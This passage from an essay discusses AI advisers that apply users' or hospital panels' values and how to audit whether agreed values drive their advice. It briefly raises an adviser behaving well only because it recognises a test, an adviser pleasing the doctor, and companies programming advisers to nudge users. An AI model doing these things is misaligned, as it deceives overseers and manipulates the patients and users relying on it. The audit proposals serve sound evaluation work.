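Some philosophers would let each user supply the adviser's values. Erler and Müller (2023) describe two such proposals in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*. Savulescu and colleagues propose an adviser that works out what the user's stated values imply in a given situation. Lara and Deckers prefer one that asks Socratic questions so that the user thinks the matter through herself. Erler and Müller warn that a company could program either kind to nudge users towards choices that suit its own interests.

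If an AI adviser can weigh each person's own values, groups no longer have to agree on what matters. A woman who badly wants to avoid surgery and a man who wants every possible test can each get suitable advice. But the adviser has to turn a short statement of someone's wishes into many specific trade-offs, and *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) suggests that models are not yet good at this. Researchers gave models a person's stated wishes about flights, flats or hotel rooms and asked how much various options were worth to her. If a model thinks she would pay $80 more for flight A than for B, and $50 more for B than for C, it should conclude that she would pay $130 more for A than for C. No single set of dollar values could account for the models' answers, and a treatment with side effects is surely harder to value than a flight.

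The experiment by Park and colleagues gives another reason for caution. One chatbot followed people's questionnaires in both its reasons and its recommendation, which is roughly what Savulescu and colleagues propose. People chose it only 31 per cent of the time, slightly less often than chance. The questionnaire may have been too crude, or people who ask for advice may not want a verdict based on their own values. The second explanation would favour the Socratic version.

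Asking the user is the weakest method when other people are at risk. If she says that strangers don't matter to her, an adviser that follows her values will recommend the antibiotic despite the risk to them.

### Whether the agreed values drive the advice

Suppose a hospital panel decides that a transplant adviser should count expected benefit and waiting time but ignore past drinking. The hospital can test this without inspecting the adviser's internals by changing the drinking history in a few hundred cases and checking whether the ranking changes. It should repeat the test in the formats its staff actually use, because a model's exchange rates between values can differ greatly between a news article and a bare question.

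Open-ended advice needs a looser measure. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) proposes one for everyday dilemmas from Reddit. For any two values *i* and *j*, it calculates

*R*ᵢⱼ = dilemmas in which the model favours *i* over *j* ÷ dilemmas in which both values are at stake.

If a panel wanted honesty to come before loyalty, but the model put honesty first in only 40 per cent of the dilemmas where the two conflict, the hospital would know that the training had not worked.

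A good result would be less conclusive. The adviser might match the panel's priorities because it recognised that it was being tested, or because the doctors in the test cases happened to want what the panel wanted. Its written reasons may not show which, and its report of its weights would be only a rough guide. Auditors could also look in the model's internal activity for the pattern that represents the doctor's own preference, suppress it, and run the cases again. If the rankings change more than they do after suppressing random patterns, the adviser has been pleasing the doctor. Auditors should also suppress the pattern for waiting time, which should change the rankings if waiting time was driving the advice.

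Nobody has yet done this for a set of values that a panel agreed on. It may be difficult, because a concept like fairness could be spread over many patterns, and Li and colleagues found no compact mechanism even for a simple hint. But the same check would address Lindsey's worry about narrow training. If suppressing the pattern for waiting time changes how the adviser ranks kidney patients but not how it ranks patients waiting for a new hip, the adviser has learned a rule about kidneys, and the panel's priorities are not guiding the rest of its advice.
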